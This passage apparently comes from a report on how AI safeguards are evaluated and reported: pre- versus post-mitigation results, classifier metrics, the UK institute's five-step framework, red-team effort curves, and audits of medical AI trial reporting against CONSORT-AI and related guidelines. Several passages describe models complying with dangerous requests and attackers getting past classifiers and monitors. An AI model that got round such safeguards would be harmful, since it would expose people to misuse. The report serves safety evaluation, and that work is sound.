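The chat service's main model gives 200 harmful replies to the 1,000 requests when both classifiers are switched off. With everything on, ten harmful replies reach the user. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers should publish both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results.

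The pre-mitigation result shows how much harm is possible if the safeguards fail, or if someone steals the model and runs it without them. The post-mitigation result shows whether the safeguards work in use. If a developer publishes only a good post-mitigation result, readers cannot tell whether the safeguards are strong or the model lacks dangerous knowledge. If the model lacks that knowledge, the same safeguards could fail as soon as the developer installs a more capable one.

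Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models available at the time. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated capability from chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and recorded how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
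|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

o1 looks like GPT-4o in the first column of results and like the two less knowledgeable models in the second. Only the two columns together show that o1's safety depended heavily on its refusals, so theft of its weights would be more serious. Bowen and colleagues call their cut-offs of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance arbitrary. Correct answers to chemistry questions are also a weak measure of whether a model could help somebody build a weapon. The case study is a convincing argument for publishing both results, but it doesn't convincingly rank the models.

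Developers who publish a pre-mitigation result need to state which mitigations they removed. The 200 harmful replies come from a main model that still refuses most requests. A version trained not to refuse might give useful help with many more, and its count would matter most if someone stole the model and trained it to stop refusing. The figure of 200 matters for the twelve exempted laboratories because it replaces the ledger's range of 40 to 940 harmful replies.

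Testing only the model can also make a product look less safe than it is. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues criticise earlier studies of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) for testing models without the filters used in real products.

### OpenAI's report on a safeguard model

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) is an example of a report on a component. The two models, which anyone can download, classify text according to a policy the customer writes. In OpenAI's internal test, the models had to apply several policies to each text at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected label for every policy. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general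 model.

A developer cannot calculate a miss rate from the 46.3% figure, because a text that breaks one policy counts as an error if the model flags it correctly but also applies a second label by mistake. A filter would still have blocked that text. The other main scores have a similar problem. On an older moderation dataset, both models had an F1 score of 82.9%. F1 combines the share of harmful texts that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct, so a score of 82.9% could mean a miss rate anywhere from zero to about 29%, depending on how many flags are wrong.

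Most of the report's remaining results describe how the models behave when people chat with them directly. OpenAI repeatedly says it does not recommend this use, but it tested it because anyone who downloads the models can use them that way. In one test, the larger model avoided unsafe output in 79.2% of difficult conversations about violent crime. This figure measures the safety of the model's own replies, not the share of harmful text it catches as a filter. The larger model also scored up to 85.3% in Spanish on a translated test of general knowledge. OpenAI notes that this test does not directly assess classification, so the chat service's developer could not have learned of the four failures in Spanish from that score.

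OpenAI also describes how it uses a related internal model, Safety Reasoner. Because the model is slow and expensive to run, smaller and faster classifiers first select which content it should assess, as the probe does in Anthropic's cyber safeguards. In some cases, Safety Reasoner runs in the background while the user is already reading the reply. The report gives no scores for the whole system and makes no claim about it. It does list limitations, including that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A customer who builds a product with gpt-oss-safeguard has to supply the evidence about the whole product.

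### The UK institute's five steps

The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models and their safeguards, proposes a five-step structure for that evidence in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*.

The developer first states what the safeguards must achieve. A usage policy that forbids users from seeking help with chemical weapons is a rule for users, so the developer turns it into a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from getting that help. The institute recommends that the developer name the attackers it has in mind and state any assumptions. For the chat service, the requirement might cover a person with a chemistry degree and several accounts, but not a state with its own laboratories.

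In the second step, the developer lists the safeguards it plans to use. In the institute's terms, system safeguards keep people who have access from getting harmful output, access safeguards keep dangerous people from getting access, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. The chat service's two classifiers are system safeguards, suspending an account is an access safeguard, and retraining a classifier after a new attack is a maintenance safeguard.

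Next, the developer documents evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. It can use red-team tests, fixed datasets or automated attacks, and the institute wants outside parties either to gather the evidence or to assess it. Red-team results may cover all the safeguards together or individual ones. A developer could go back to multiplying scores at this step, so any component results should come with a test of the complete service or an argument about how the failures overlap.

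The fourth step is to plan regular reassessments, because attackers find new methods after release. The chat service's developer might repeat the red-team test every three months and whenever a change to the inventory invalidates earlier results.

Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the requirement, and writes down why. The institute sees value in letting relevant outsiders criticise this justification and publishing a version with sensitive details removed. The amount of evidence needed depends on the decision. *The Illusion of Evaluation* notes that one verified case of real help with a chemical weapon can justify restricting access, even if nobody knows how common such cases are. The two replies with workable instructions would therefore be enough to delay the June release, although two failures are far too few to estimate the failure rate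 precisely.

The five steps are useful because each conclusion has to refer back to a requirement. A high F1 score doesn't clearly fit into the structure until the developer explains which requirement it supports and for which attackers.

### The minimum for a whole-system claim

Several groups, including FAR.AI, have proposed broader standards for what developers should publish. For a claim about a composite system to be checkable at all, its report should contain at least the following:

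- the requirement, the exact configuration that the developer tested, and the interface through which testers reached it
- the number of harmful requests that each component received, stopped and passed on, with the failure rate of the whole service and its margin of error
- the false-positive rate of the whole service at the same settings
- results with safeguards switched off, and a list of which ones
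- who attacked the service, for how long, with what access, and what they obtained
- the kinds of attack that nobody tested, and the date or change after which the results lapse

Tester effort is easy to leave out, but it greatly changes what a result means. "Testers found three failures" could describe an afternoon's work by two employees or a month's work by twenty specialists. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) suggests a better measure. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, red team members try to get them answered, and the developer plots the number of requests each member has succeeded with against the time spent. If the best of ten testers on the chat service needed 30 hours for the first success and two more hours for the next five, the curve would show that one discovery had led to the rest, which an average over all ten testers would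 hide.

The report also needs to describe the testers' access. They might know the order of the components, see the classifiers' scores, or have accounts that staff have agreed not to suspend. Testers with these advantages should find weaknesses sooner than a real attacker, so their failure to find any is more reassuring. If they had less time or information than a determined attacker, their failure is only weak evidence that the system is safe.

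*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* adjusts the red team's curves for safeguards that the developer assesses separately, such as banning accounts. This raises the problem of dependence again, because an attacker whose messages look harmless to both classifiers may look harmless to the monitor too. Case 10 of the ledger got past all of them. The developer should measure how quickly staff suspend the accounts of testers who have already beaten the classifiers, since a suspension rate for ordinary abusive users would probably be too optimistic.

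## How completely medical AI trials follow the guidelines

Three research teams have audited medical AI trials against CONSORT-AI, and their headline figures for adherence ranged from about half to 90%. The teams examined different trials and used different scoring rules. The choice of rule alone can change the result for an item by more than 30 percentage points.

### Three audits of CONSORT-AI

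In September 2022, Martindale and colleagues searched for reports of AI trials submitted to journals after CONSORT-AI appeared two years earlier, and found 65. The largest groups tested software that assists doctors during endoscopy (13 trials), improves medical images (11) or classifies them (9), and seven tested chatbots. Pairs of reviewers scored each report on 51 items, 37 from the general CONSORT 2010 guideline and 14 specific to AI. The median score was 90%. Several team members had helped write CONSORT-AI, so they knew what each item meant but were also judging the uptake of their own guideline.

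*Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* (Zhong, Zhu and Huang, 2025) scored 19 trial reports on the 14 AI items of CONSORT-AI and 21 trial protocols on the 15 items of SPIRIT-AI, marking each item yes or no. The trial reports satisfied 65% of the items and the protocols 68%. At least five of the protocols were published before SPIRIT-AI, so they could not have followed it.

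Ko and colleagues examined the most recent sample, 74 reports of generative AI trials from 2022 to April 2026. They turned every requirement in CONSORT-AI and its explanatory text into a closed question, and counted an item as reported only if the report satisfied every applicable question. By this standard, the trials reported 500 of 1,027 applicable items, or 49%.

The table compares the results for ten of the 14 AI items. The other four concern the title and abstract, the intended use and the choice of participants, and at least 79% of the reports in each audit satisfied them.

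| CONSORT-AI item | Martindale and colleagues, 65 trials | Zhong and colleagues, 19 trials | Ko and colleagues, 74 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements for input data, 4a(ii) | 74% | 26% | 4.1% |
| Integration into the trial setting, 4b | 98% | 100% | 28.4% |
| Version, 5(i) | 20% | 63% | 23.0% |
| How investigators acquired and selected input, 5(ii) | 97% | 68% | 12.2% |
| Poor-quality or missing input, 5(iii) | 63% | 11% | 0% |
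| Human handling of input, 5(iv) | 97% | 79% | 33.8% |
| Output, 5(v) | 100% | 79% | 94.6% |
| How people used the output, 5(vi) | 100% | 74% | 51.5% |
| Error analysis, 19 | 77% | 11% | 36.5% |
| Access to the system or code, 25 | 42% | 16% | 41.9% |

In all three audits, most reports did not say whether others could obtain the system or its code. In two of the audits, fewer than a quarter of reports adequately reported the system's version. Zhong and colleagues found that 63% did, which is hard to reconcile with the 20% found by Martindale and colleagues. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since the 95% confidence interval for the 63% runs from 38% to 84%.

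The two teams may have counted different things as a version. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, found that many trial reports give the date developers built the algorithm instead of a version number. Reviewers have to decide whether to count such a date as a version, and Zhong and colleagues do not explain what they accepted.

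The share of teams that analysed their errors may be lower than 36.5%, because a report could satisfy Ko and colleagues' version of item 19 by explaining why the investigators had done no analysis.

The protocols in Zhong and colleagues' sample had much the same gaps as the trial reports. Only 24% included a plan for finding and analysing errors or a reason for having none, and 10% explained how investigators would handle poor-quality input. For most of these trials, readers will have no plan to compare with the final error analysis.

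### Why the headline figures differ

The choice of items explains a little of the difference. Martindale and colleagues' 90% includes the general items, on which AI trials did slightly better (a median of 92%) than on the AI items (86%). The 90% is also a median across trials, while the other two headline figures are shares of all items. Martindale and colleagues' results for the 14 AI items average about 82%, which is the fairest figure to compare with Zhong and colleagues' 65% and Ko and colleagues' 49%.

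How a review scores items that do not apply to a trial can greatly change the compliance rate it reports. Suppose an item applies to only 10 of 20 trials, and five of those 10 report it. Martindale and colleagues counted "not applicable" as agreement, which would give 15 of 20, or 75%. Ko and colleagues excluded such cases, which would give 5 of 10, or 50%. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston, 2026) scored them as failures, which would give 5 of 20, or 25%.

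This rule made almost no difference to Ko and colleagues' result. They judged an item inapplicable in only nine of 1,036 cases, and counting all nine as agreement would leave their total at 49%. The rule may have raised Martindale and colleagues' figures considerably, but the size of the effect is unclear because their results combine "yes" with "not applicable". They note, for example, that some endoscopy software automatically rejects images it cannot process, which may make the item on poor-quality input inapplicable. If they judged that item inapplicable to all 13 endoscopy trials, those trials would account for 20 of the 63 percentage points.

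The reviewers also differed in how finely they divided each item. Both groups required a report to fulfil every component of an item, except that Martindale and colleagues did not require the abstract to give the type of model. But Ko and colleagues split the items into more components. For item 5(i), they looked for the version and for the further details listed in the explanatory text, such as whether the version changed during the trial. A report that gave only an exact version number would fail, so more than 23% of the reports may have stated the version.

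Ko and colleagues tested how much their rule mattered by giving partial credit, so that a report satisfying two of three questions scored 67% instead of zero. The result rose from 33.8% to 68.7% for human handling of input and from 12.2% to 46.2% for acquiring and selecting input. Reports that fell short on human handling had still satisfied about half the questions on average. The result for poor-quality input rose only from 0% to 5.3%, so strict scoring cannot explain why that item did so badly.

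The items on access and output support the same explanation. Ko and colleagues asked a single question about each, so partial answers were not possible. Their results are close to Martindale and colleagues' (41.9% against 42% for access, and 94.6% against 100% for output). The largest gaps are on items that Ko and colleagues divided into several questions.

Some of the gap is real, however. All 23 reports on tools for clinicians explained how the output affected decisions, matching the 100% that Martindale and colleagues found. Only six of the 38 reports on tools for patients or the public did so. Patients who get advice from a chatbot at home may follow, ignore or misunderstand it, and a report that omits what they were told about interpreting the answers leaves out much of the intervention. Most of the tools in Martindale and colleagues' sample were for clinicians, so its higher score on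 this item reflects different products as well as different scoring.

Ko and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated their questions and that another set could give different results. Their two reviewers agreed closely when applying the questions, with a kappa of 0.81. This shows that they understood the questions in the same way, but another team could apply a different set just as consistently.

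The scoring rule would matter even more for a composite system. Suppose the model report for the invented chat service gives exact versions for the main model and the input classifier but not for the output classifier or the monitor. A reviewer who expects one version for the whole product would pass the item, one who expects a version for every component would fail it, and one who gives partial credit would score it at 50%. A developer who publishes an adherence score should therefore state how it divided the items, how it treated inapplicable ones and whether it gave partial credit.

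### How many authors and journals use CONSORT-AI

Few trial reports cite the CONSORT-AI guideline. Ten of the 65 reports in Martindale and colleagues' sample cited it, as did nine of the 74 in Ko and colleagues' sample. The share was no higher in the second sample, even though it is several years newer and trial authors had much longer to learn about the guideline. In both samples, more than 60% of reports cited no reporting guideline.

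Journals have given authors little reason to use CONSORT-AI. The 65 trials appeared in 52 journals. In May 2023, two of these journals required CONSORT-AI and one recommended it, although its developers had contacted the editors of more than 110 medical journals. By contrast, 28 of the 52 required CONSORT 2010, the general guideline for trials, and seven more recommended it.

*Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals*, a more recent survey of 100 journals, suggests that the problem persists. Of these journals, 97 mentioned AI in their instructions to authors, but only one endorsed a reporting guideline specific to AI. That journal required both CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI. Unfamiliarity with AI is therefore a poor explanation for the missing requirements. Martindale and colleagues suggest that submission websites could ask authors what kind of study they have done and then automatically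 supply the right checklist.

Reports that cite CONSORT-AI are more complete. In Ko and colleagues' sample, the nine that cited it met 64.0% of applicable items, compared with 46.6% for the other 65. Martindale and colleagues found median compliance across all 51 items of 96% for trials that cited CONSORT-AI, 92% for those that cited only the general guideline and 84% for those that cited none.

These gaps do not show that the guideline made reporting more complete. Careful authors are more likely both to look for a guideline and to describe their methods fully, so their reports might have been more complete than others even without it. Martindale and colleagues' data contain a sign of this. Trials in journals that required the general 2010 guideline had a median of 86% on the AI items, compared with 79% in journals that required no guideline. The 2010 guideline contains none of those items,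 so its checklist cannot have prompted authors to report them. Martindale and colleagues suggest that journals with such requirements may also edit more strictly.

The two groups of reports in Ko and colleagues' sample also covered different kinds of product. According to their lists of trials, only one of the nine reports citing CONSORT-AI concerned a tool for patients or the public, compared with 37 of the other 65. Reports on such tools rarely explain how people used the output, so the nine had an advantage on that item whether or not their authors had read CONSORT-AI. This can explain only part of the gap, which is more than two items per report. Because only nine reports cited CONSORT-AI, a few unusually thorough research teams could explain much of the rest.

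A citation to a guideline is a weak measure of whether the author used its checklist. Of the six trials in Martindale and colleagues' sample that satisfied every AI item, one did not mention CONSORT-AI. An author may also add the citation just before submission and change nothing else.

### Missing details that the checklist does not cover

Adherence scores cover only the items on the checklist. CONSORT-AI has no item on the system prompt, so a report could score 100% while omitting the instructions that governed every answer the patients received. Ko and colleagues found that only 20 of the 74 reports (27%) gave the system prompt.

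The checklist also omits the settings for generating text, which can change results substantially. Ko and colleagues cite a simulation in which researchers submitted four emergency cases to GPT-4o, 250 times each at five temperature settings. With physical examination findings included, the accuracy of the leading diagnosis was 100% at a temperature of 0 and 89.4% at 1.0. The average number of different diagnoses across repetitions rose from 4.5 to about 26. If a trial report doesn't state the temperature, a hospital that repeats the trial with the same model at a higher temperature could get noticeably worse advice and have no way to find out why.

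Investigators also described off-the-shelf products such as ChatGPT less fully than other systems. These products were the subject of 37 of the 74 reports, and investigators fully explained how the product fitted into the trial setting in only five of them, compared with 12 of 32 for customised systems and three of three for purpose-built ones. Ko and colleagues suspect that investigators thought everyone already knew how off-the-shelf products work. But the product's name does not identify what the patients used, because a public chat website may add hidden instructions or a web search.

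### Audits against other guidelines

No full audit against TRIPOD-LLM appears to exist yet. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It checked 246 radiology studies against selected elements from TRIPOD-LLM and from MI-CLEAR-LLM, a shorter checklist for studies of how accurate language models are in health care.

| Detail | Share of the 246 studies that reported it |
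|---|---|
| Name of the model | 100% |
| Exact version | 27.6% |
| Date of access | 35.8% |
| Full prompts | 41.1% |
| Number of times researchers submitted each query | 22.8% |
| Settings such as temperature | 16.7% |

Another 32.9% of the studies included some of their prompts or examples of them, and 26.0% included none. Most of these studies tested a model on cases, reports or exam questions, which is far simpler to document than a clinical trial. The researchers had typed or programmed the prompts themselves and could have put them in an appendix. All the studies came out before 2025, and many before either checklist existed, so the figures show what authors left out but not whether they ignored a guideline.

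A smaller review found similar gaps. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies of kidney medicine. Most described their background and aims adequately, but the studies often omitted details of the data, prompts and model setup, and they rarely shared code.

Adherence figures also vary widely among studies of prediction models. Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, found average adherence of 28.4% to TRIPOD+AI among machine-learning models that predict how COVID-19 patients will fare. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, a review of 28 studies of cancer patients, reports average adherence of 60% to the same guideline, with a range of 48% to 73%. The difference in medical topic is unlikely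 to explain the whole gap.

Partheniadis and colleagues also found higher adherence, 38.1%, in studies of conventional statistical models. But they scored those studies against the older TRIPOD guideline, which lacks some of the requirements in TRIPOD+AI. Nearly all the studies dated from 2020 to 2022, and TRIPOD+AI appeared in April 2024. The machine-learning studies therefore scored lower partly because the reviewers held them to requirements that did not yet exist.

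There seem to be no published audits of how completely studies follow CHART or STARD-AI, both of which date from 2025. Some researchers have begun to use CHART. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* includes a completed CHART checklist as a supplement, but one checklist doesn't show how many researchers use the guideline. Vinay and colleagues warn that STARD-AI's length may discourage people from adopting it.

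### Language models as adherence checkers

Checking a report by hand can take hours, so several teams have tried using language models instead. In April 2024, Luo and colleagues gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic the text of 41 AI trials that an earlier team had scored on 11 CONSORT-AI items. The best model, a version of GPT-4, agreed with the earlier team on 86.5% of items, and the worst agreed on 61.9%.

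Luo and colleagues also scored the trials themselves, and the best model agreed with their answers on only 81.6% of items. Agreement between the two human teams had a kappa of 0.65. Some of the model's apparent errors therefore depend on which team's answers are treated as correct.

Simple agreement can also overstate how well a checker works. If 80% of items are reported, a program that always answers "reported" will agree with a perfect reviewer 80% of the time without finding any omissions. Since checking is meant to find omissions, a test should include separate counts of the missing items the checker caught and the reported items it wrongly marked as missing.

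The models did worst on the requirements for input data, where their average agreement was 48.8%, about the same as a coin toss. For one trial, GPT-4 picked out the patients' age range when the correct answer was a minimum image resolution. Martindale and colleagues' human reviewers also found this part of the checklist difficult. They often disagreed about whether a passage described the requirements for input data or the handling of poor-quality data, and the team concluded that the guideline may need to explain the distinction better. Clearer wording would also help automated checkers.

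Automated checking allows much larger audits. Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, used GPT-4o-mini to score 21,041 trials of all kinds against the general CONSORT checklist. Trials from 2010 to 2024 satisfied 57% of the items. People who checked the model's judgments on 70 articles rated 81% correct, 10% partly correct and 8% wrong.

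The model repeatedly marked items as unreported when they did not apply. For example, if a trial's methods never changed, its report usually does not mention changes, and the model treated this as an omission. Srinivasan and colleagues removed four items for this reason and acknowledge that doing so probably made the model's overall performance look better. The same mistake could easily arise with AI trials, because several CONSORT-AI requirements apply only if something happened, such as a change of version during the trial.

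Different models can also give very different scores to the same reports. Tsybulnik and colleagues had three later models score 20 trial reports from immunology journals against the general checklist, using the same prompt. The average score was 80.8% from ChatGPT-4o, 64.4% from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 54.7% from Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a journal had required a score of 90%, ChatGPT-4o would have passed five of the 20 reports and the other two models would have passed none.

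Nobody scored these trials by hand, so it is unclear which model was most accurate. The models almost always agreed on explicit items, such as the background and objectives. They disagreed most on items that required judgment, such as whether the report adequately explained why the trial had ended. ChatGPT-4o gave full marks on these items much more often than the other models did. This suggests that the models, like the human reviewers, differed mainly in how strictly they scored partial answers.

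Today's stronger models may misread fewer passages, but someone still has to decide in advance how much credit an incomplete answer deserves and write that into the prompt. A developer that uses a language model to check its own model report should publish the prompt and the checker's name with the score. It could also have the checker quote the passage that supports each "yes", though a person would still need to confirm that each quotation answers the item. Luo and colleagues found that GPT-4 invented no quotations, but in 29 of the 41 trials at least one passage it extracted differed from the one that people had chosen.

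## Whether reporting guidelines change what gets reported

Trial reports that cite CONSORT-AI are more complete than others, but this may be because careful authors are more likely to cite it. Researchers can get better evidence by comparing reports from before and after a guideline appeared, or by having a journal request a checklist for a random half of its manuscripts. Even if reports improve, patients benefit only if somebody makes a better decision as a result, and researchers need separate evidence to show that.

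### Abstracts before and after TRIPOD+AI

TRIPOD+AI, the guideline for prediction models, came out in April 2024 and includes a list of items for abstracts. *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* (Singh, 2025) checked four of those items in 522 abstracts about AI prediction models in orthopaedics, 214 from the 18 months before the guideline and 308 from the 18 months after.

| Item in the abstract | Before | After |
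|---|---|---|
| Which performance measures the investigators used | 96.7% | 98.4% |
| Number of participants and number of outcome events | 32.7% | 39.9% |
| Performance results with a margin of error | 18.7% | 16.6% |
| Study registration | 0.5% | 1.0% |

The second item needs both the number of participants and the number of events, because a test on 5,000 patients reveals little about a model if only 12 of them had the complication it predicts. After the guideline, authors gave the number of events somewhat more often (44.5%, up from 36.0%) and the number of participants somewhat less often (75.0%, down from 82.2%). Neither change was statistically significant.

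No abstract in either period met all four criteria, but only four of the 522 abstracts gave a registration number, so at most four could have. Many of the studies were probably never registered, so had no number to report.

The lack of a statistically significant change also doesn't rule out a real one. Based on Singh's counts, the 95% confidence interval for the second item runs from a fall of about 1 percentage point to a rise of about 16. For margins of error, it runs from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 5, so a large improvement on that item is unlikely.

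One person scored all the abstracts, which came from a single specialty, and the full articles may have been more complete. The period was also short, and many of the later studies were under way or already submitted to a journal before April 2024. Singh notes that systematic reviews still often omitted key items at least seven years after their guideline, PRISMA, appeared. The study is good evidence that TRIPOD+AI had no quick, large effect on orthopaedic abstracts, but it provides little evidence about the effect over a decade.

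A comparison over a longer period was more encouraging. *Assessment of reporting quality of randomized controlled trials*, which covers trials of a type of dietary fibre, found that trials from 2010 onwards reported 15 of 36 CONSORT items significantly better than earlier trials did. But much else changed in that time. For example, leading medical journals had begun to require registration, one of the improved items, in 2005 under a separate policy. A comparison over many years therefore cannot separate the guideline's effect from that of other changes, though a comparison over 18 months may miss a slow effect.

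### Journals that endorse CONSORT

Comparing journals over the same period avoids part of this problem. In the earliest such comparison, published in 2001, the developers of CONSORT reported that trials were more completely described in three journals that endorsed it than in one that did not. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises a much larger Cochrane review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials.

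The review compared endorsing journals with other journals on 27 measures of completeness. Endorsing journals did better on 25, five of them significantly at the 1% level. The largest significant difference for a single item was in how often trials adequately described allocation concealment, which means preventing the person who enrols patients from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. Trials in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to do so (99% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61). If 30% of trials in other journals described it adequately, about 54% of those in endorsing journals would.

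Trials in the two groups described the treatment itself equally well (ratio 1.00, interval 0.95 to 1.05). This matters for AI because CONSORT-AI attaches six of its additions to the item on treatment description. But the narrow interval suggests that most trials in both groups already described their treatments adequately by the reviewers' standards, which left little room for improvement. Descriptions of AI systems have much more room to improve, so the finding may not apply to them.

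None of the 50 evaluations was a randomised experiment, so stricter editing may again explain part of the difference. Three of the reviewers belonged to the executive of the CONSORT Group. The review defined endorsement loosely, counting any journal that recommended CONSORT in its instructions to authors. Turner and colleagues could not determine which journals checked that authors had complied. The review therefore suggests that endorsement helps somewhat, but does not show how much enforcement would add.

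### A randomised trial of checklist requests

Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, tested a way to enforce the ARRIVE guidelines, which cover reports of animal experiments. Between March and June 2015, the journal PLOS ONE randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts on such experiments either to its usual process or to one in which it also asked for a completed ARRIVE checklist. It emailed authors in the second group to say that their manuscript could not advance without the checklist, and that they should give the page on which they had addressed each item. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the trial.

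PLOS ONE accepted 672 of the manuscripts, 332 from the checklist group and 340 from the other group. Trained reviewers scored each one against 38 subitems without knowing its group. No manuscript satisfied them all. The median manuscript in the checklist group satisfied 39.5% of the relevant subitems, compared with 36.8% in the other group. Only the subitem on how the animals were kept improved significantly, with 74.1% of manuscripts in the checklist group describing this, compared with 52.1% in the other group.

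The researchers may have missed smaller improvements because they designed the trial to detect a rise of about 20 percentage points on a single subitem. The checklist group scored higher on 29 of the 38 subitems and lower on six, usually by a few points, which suggests that the checklist had a slight general benefit. The checklist also delayed manuscripts, which spent a median of nine days in the editorial office instead of six.

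The subitem that improved is one that authors can easily fix while writing. They know the temperature of the animal house and what the animals ate, and need only a reminder to include these details. A reminder at submission comes too late for a team that did not blind the people who measured the results. Reporting of blinding barely differed between the groups (19.2% and 18.8%).

Randomisation was reported more often with the checklist (41.5%) than without it (29.1%), though Hair and colleagues did not test this difference for significance. Authors could satisfy the question by stating that they had not assigned animals at random, so here too a reminder could help after the experiment was over. Developers of composite systems would therefore gain more from a checklist before they start testing, when they can still arrange a test of the whole service or record what each component blocked.

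Nobody at PLOS ONE compared the checklists with the manuscripts. Manuscripts went forward even if authors ignored a second request, as happened with 31 of the 332. Hair and colleagues conclude that a "mandatory" checklist without such checks has little or no effect. They also recommend shorter lists, perhaps starting with the few items that matter most.

Enforcement may work because of checking, but the evidence for this is weaker. Hair and colleagues cite a non-randomised comparison in which ten Nature journals made authors complete a different checklist at the first revision. Reporting improved significantly more in those journals than in similar ones. Singh goes further and claims that requiring a checklist at submission significantly improves reporting, but one of the sources cited for this is a systematic review's protocol, written before there were results. The PLOS ONE trial is stronger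 evidence, and it found almost no benefit from a submission checklist alone.

### Public summaries of AI medical devices

The public summary for a medical device cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) resembles a model report more closely than a journal article does. The manufacturer supplies the evidence, the product is already for sale when customers read the summary, and much of what the company knows may remain private. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) pathway, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The pathway does not always require a new clinical study.

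In 2021, the FDA called for more transparency about AI devices and closer monitoring of their safety and bias. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compares the public summaries of devices cleared before 2021 with those of devices cleared from 2021 to July 2023, covering 691 devices in total.

| Information about the device | Before 2021 (437 devices) | From 2021 (254 devices) |
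|---|---|---|
| Whether data collection was retrospective or prospective | 39.4% | 52.4% |
| Efficacy results | 23.8% | 35.8% |
| Assessment of demographic bias | 2.5% | 19.3% |
| Test or validation data available online | 1.6% | 28.4% |
| Results of a safety assessment | 36.8% | 13.4% |
| Associated peer-reviewed paper | 43.7% | 31.9% |

Disclosure improved on bias and efficacy but fell sharply on safety. The fall may reflect a change in the products. Some of the safety assessments covered electrical faults or materials that touch the skin, which do not apply to standalone software, and the comparison does not adjust for device type. The newer devices have also had less time to be covered in a published paper. The improvements are equally hard to attribute to the FDA's call, because academic and public concern about bias in AI was growing at the same time.

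More recent summaries have similar gaps. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reviewed all 168 AI devices authorised in 2024. Only 29.2% of the summaries gave both sensitivity (the share of true cases the device detects) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly clears). These measures don't apply to some devices, such as those that only sharpen an image, so the true shortfall is smaller than 70.8%. The race or ethnicity of the people in the test data appeared in 15.5% of summaries, up from 3.6% in an earlier review of devices authorised through 2023.

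Almarie and colleagues' figures are a poor test of the effect of the FDA's 2024 guidance on AI devices. The median device spent 162 days under review, so manufacturers had submitted many of these devices before the FDA issued the guidance. The agency also published joint principles with the Canadian and British regulators, announced in *CDRH Issues Guiding Principles for Transparency of Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. The principles encourage manufacturers to consider who will use the information and in what setting.

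When companies choose what to disclose, they tend to explain how to use a product more fully than how they built it. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public documentation of 14 medical AI products, which earned between 6.4% and 60.9% of the available points. The documentation described the inputs and outputs of all 14 products, but it gave the origin of the training data for only five and the labelling method for three. A customer could operate any of these products but could rarely judge whether it would work on patients unlike those in the training data.

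A device can be well tested and still have a poor summary. *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices*, a preprint by people who have developed several cleared devices, argues that critics often infer weak validation when the problem may only be limited disclosure. The writers have an interest in this conclusion, but the distinction is valid because the FDA can receive evidence that never appears in the summary. However, a hospital that has only the summaries cannot tell which devices had strong undisclosed evidence and which had none.

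### Whether better reports lead to safer decisions

Singh, Turner and colleagues, and Hair and colleagues measured what authors wrote, not whether a doctor, hospital or regulator made a better decision after reading a more complete report. The closest evidence on safety comes from recalls of AI devices.

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, sorted 903 devices by what their public documents disclosed about clinical studies. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined recalls of the same devices.

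| Public information about a clinical study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a study | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| States that there was no study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Does not mention whether there was one | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The simple percentages exaggerate the link. Devices that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone, and some of these recalls had nothing to do with AI. Lin and colleagues list one for lubricating grease that spoiled head scans and one for a faulty locking mechanism. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for the type of device and other factors, the estimated recall rate was 1.39 times as high when information about a study was missing as when the manufacturer reported one. The 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true ratio, ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so it included 1, which would mean no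 difference. Ren and colleagues counted this as an increased risk because their threshold was only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1.

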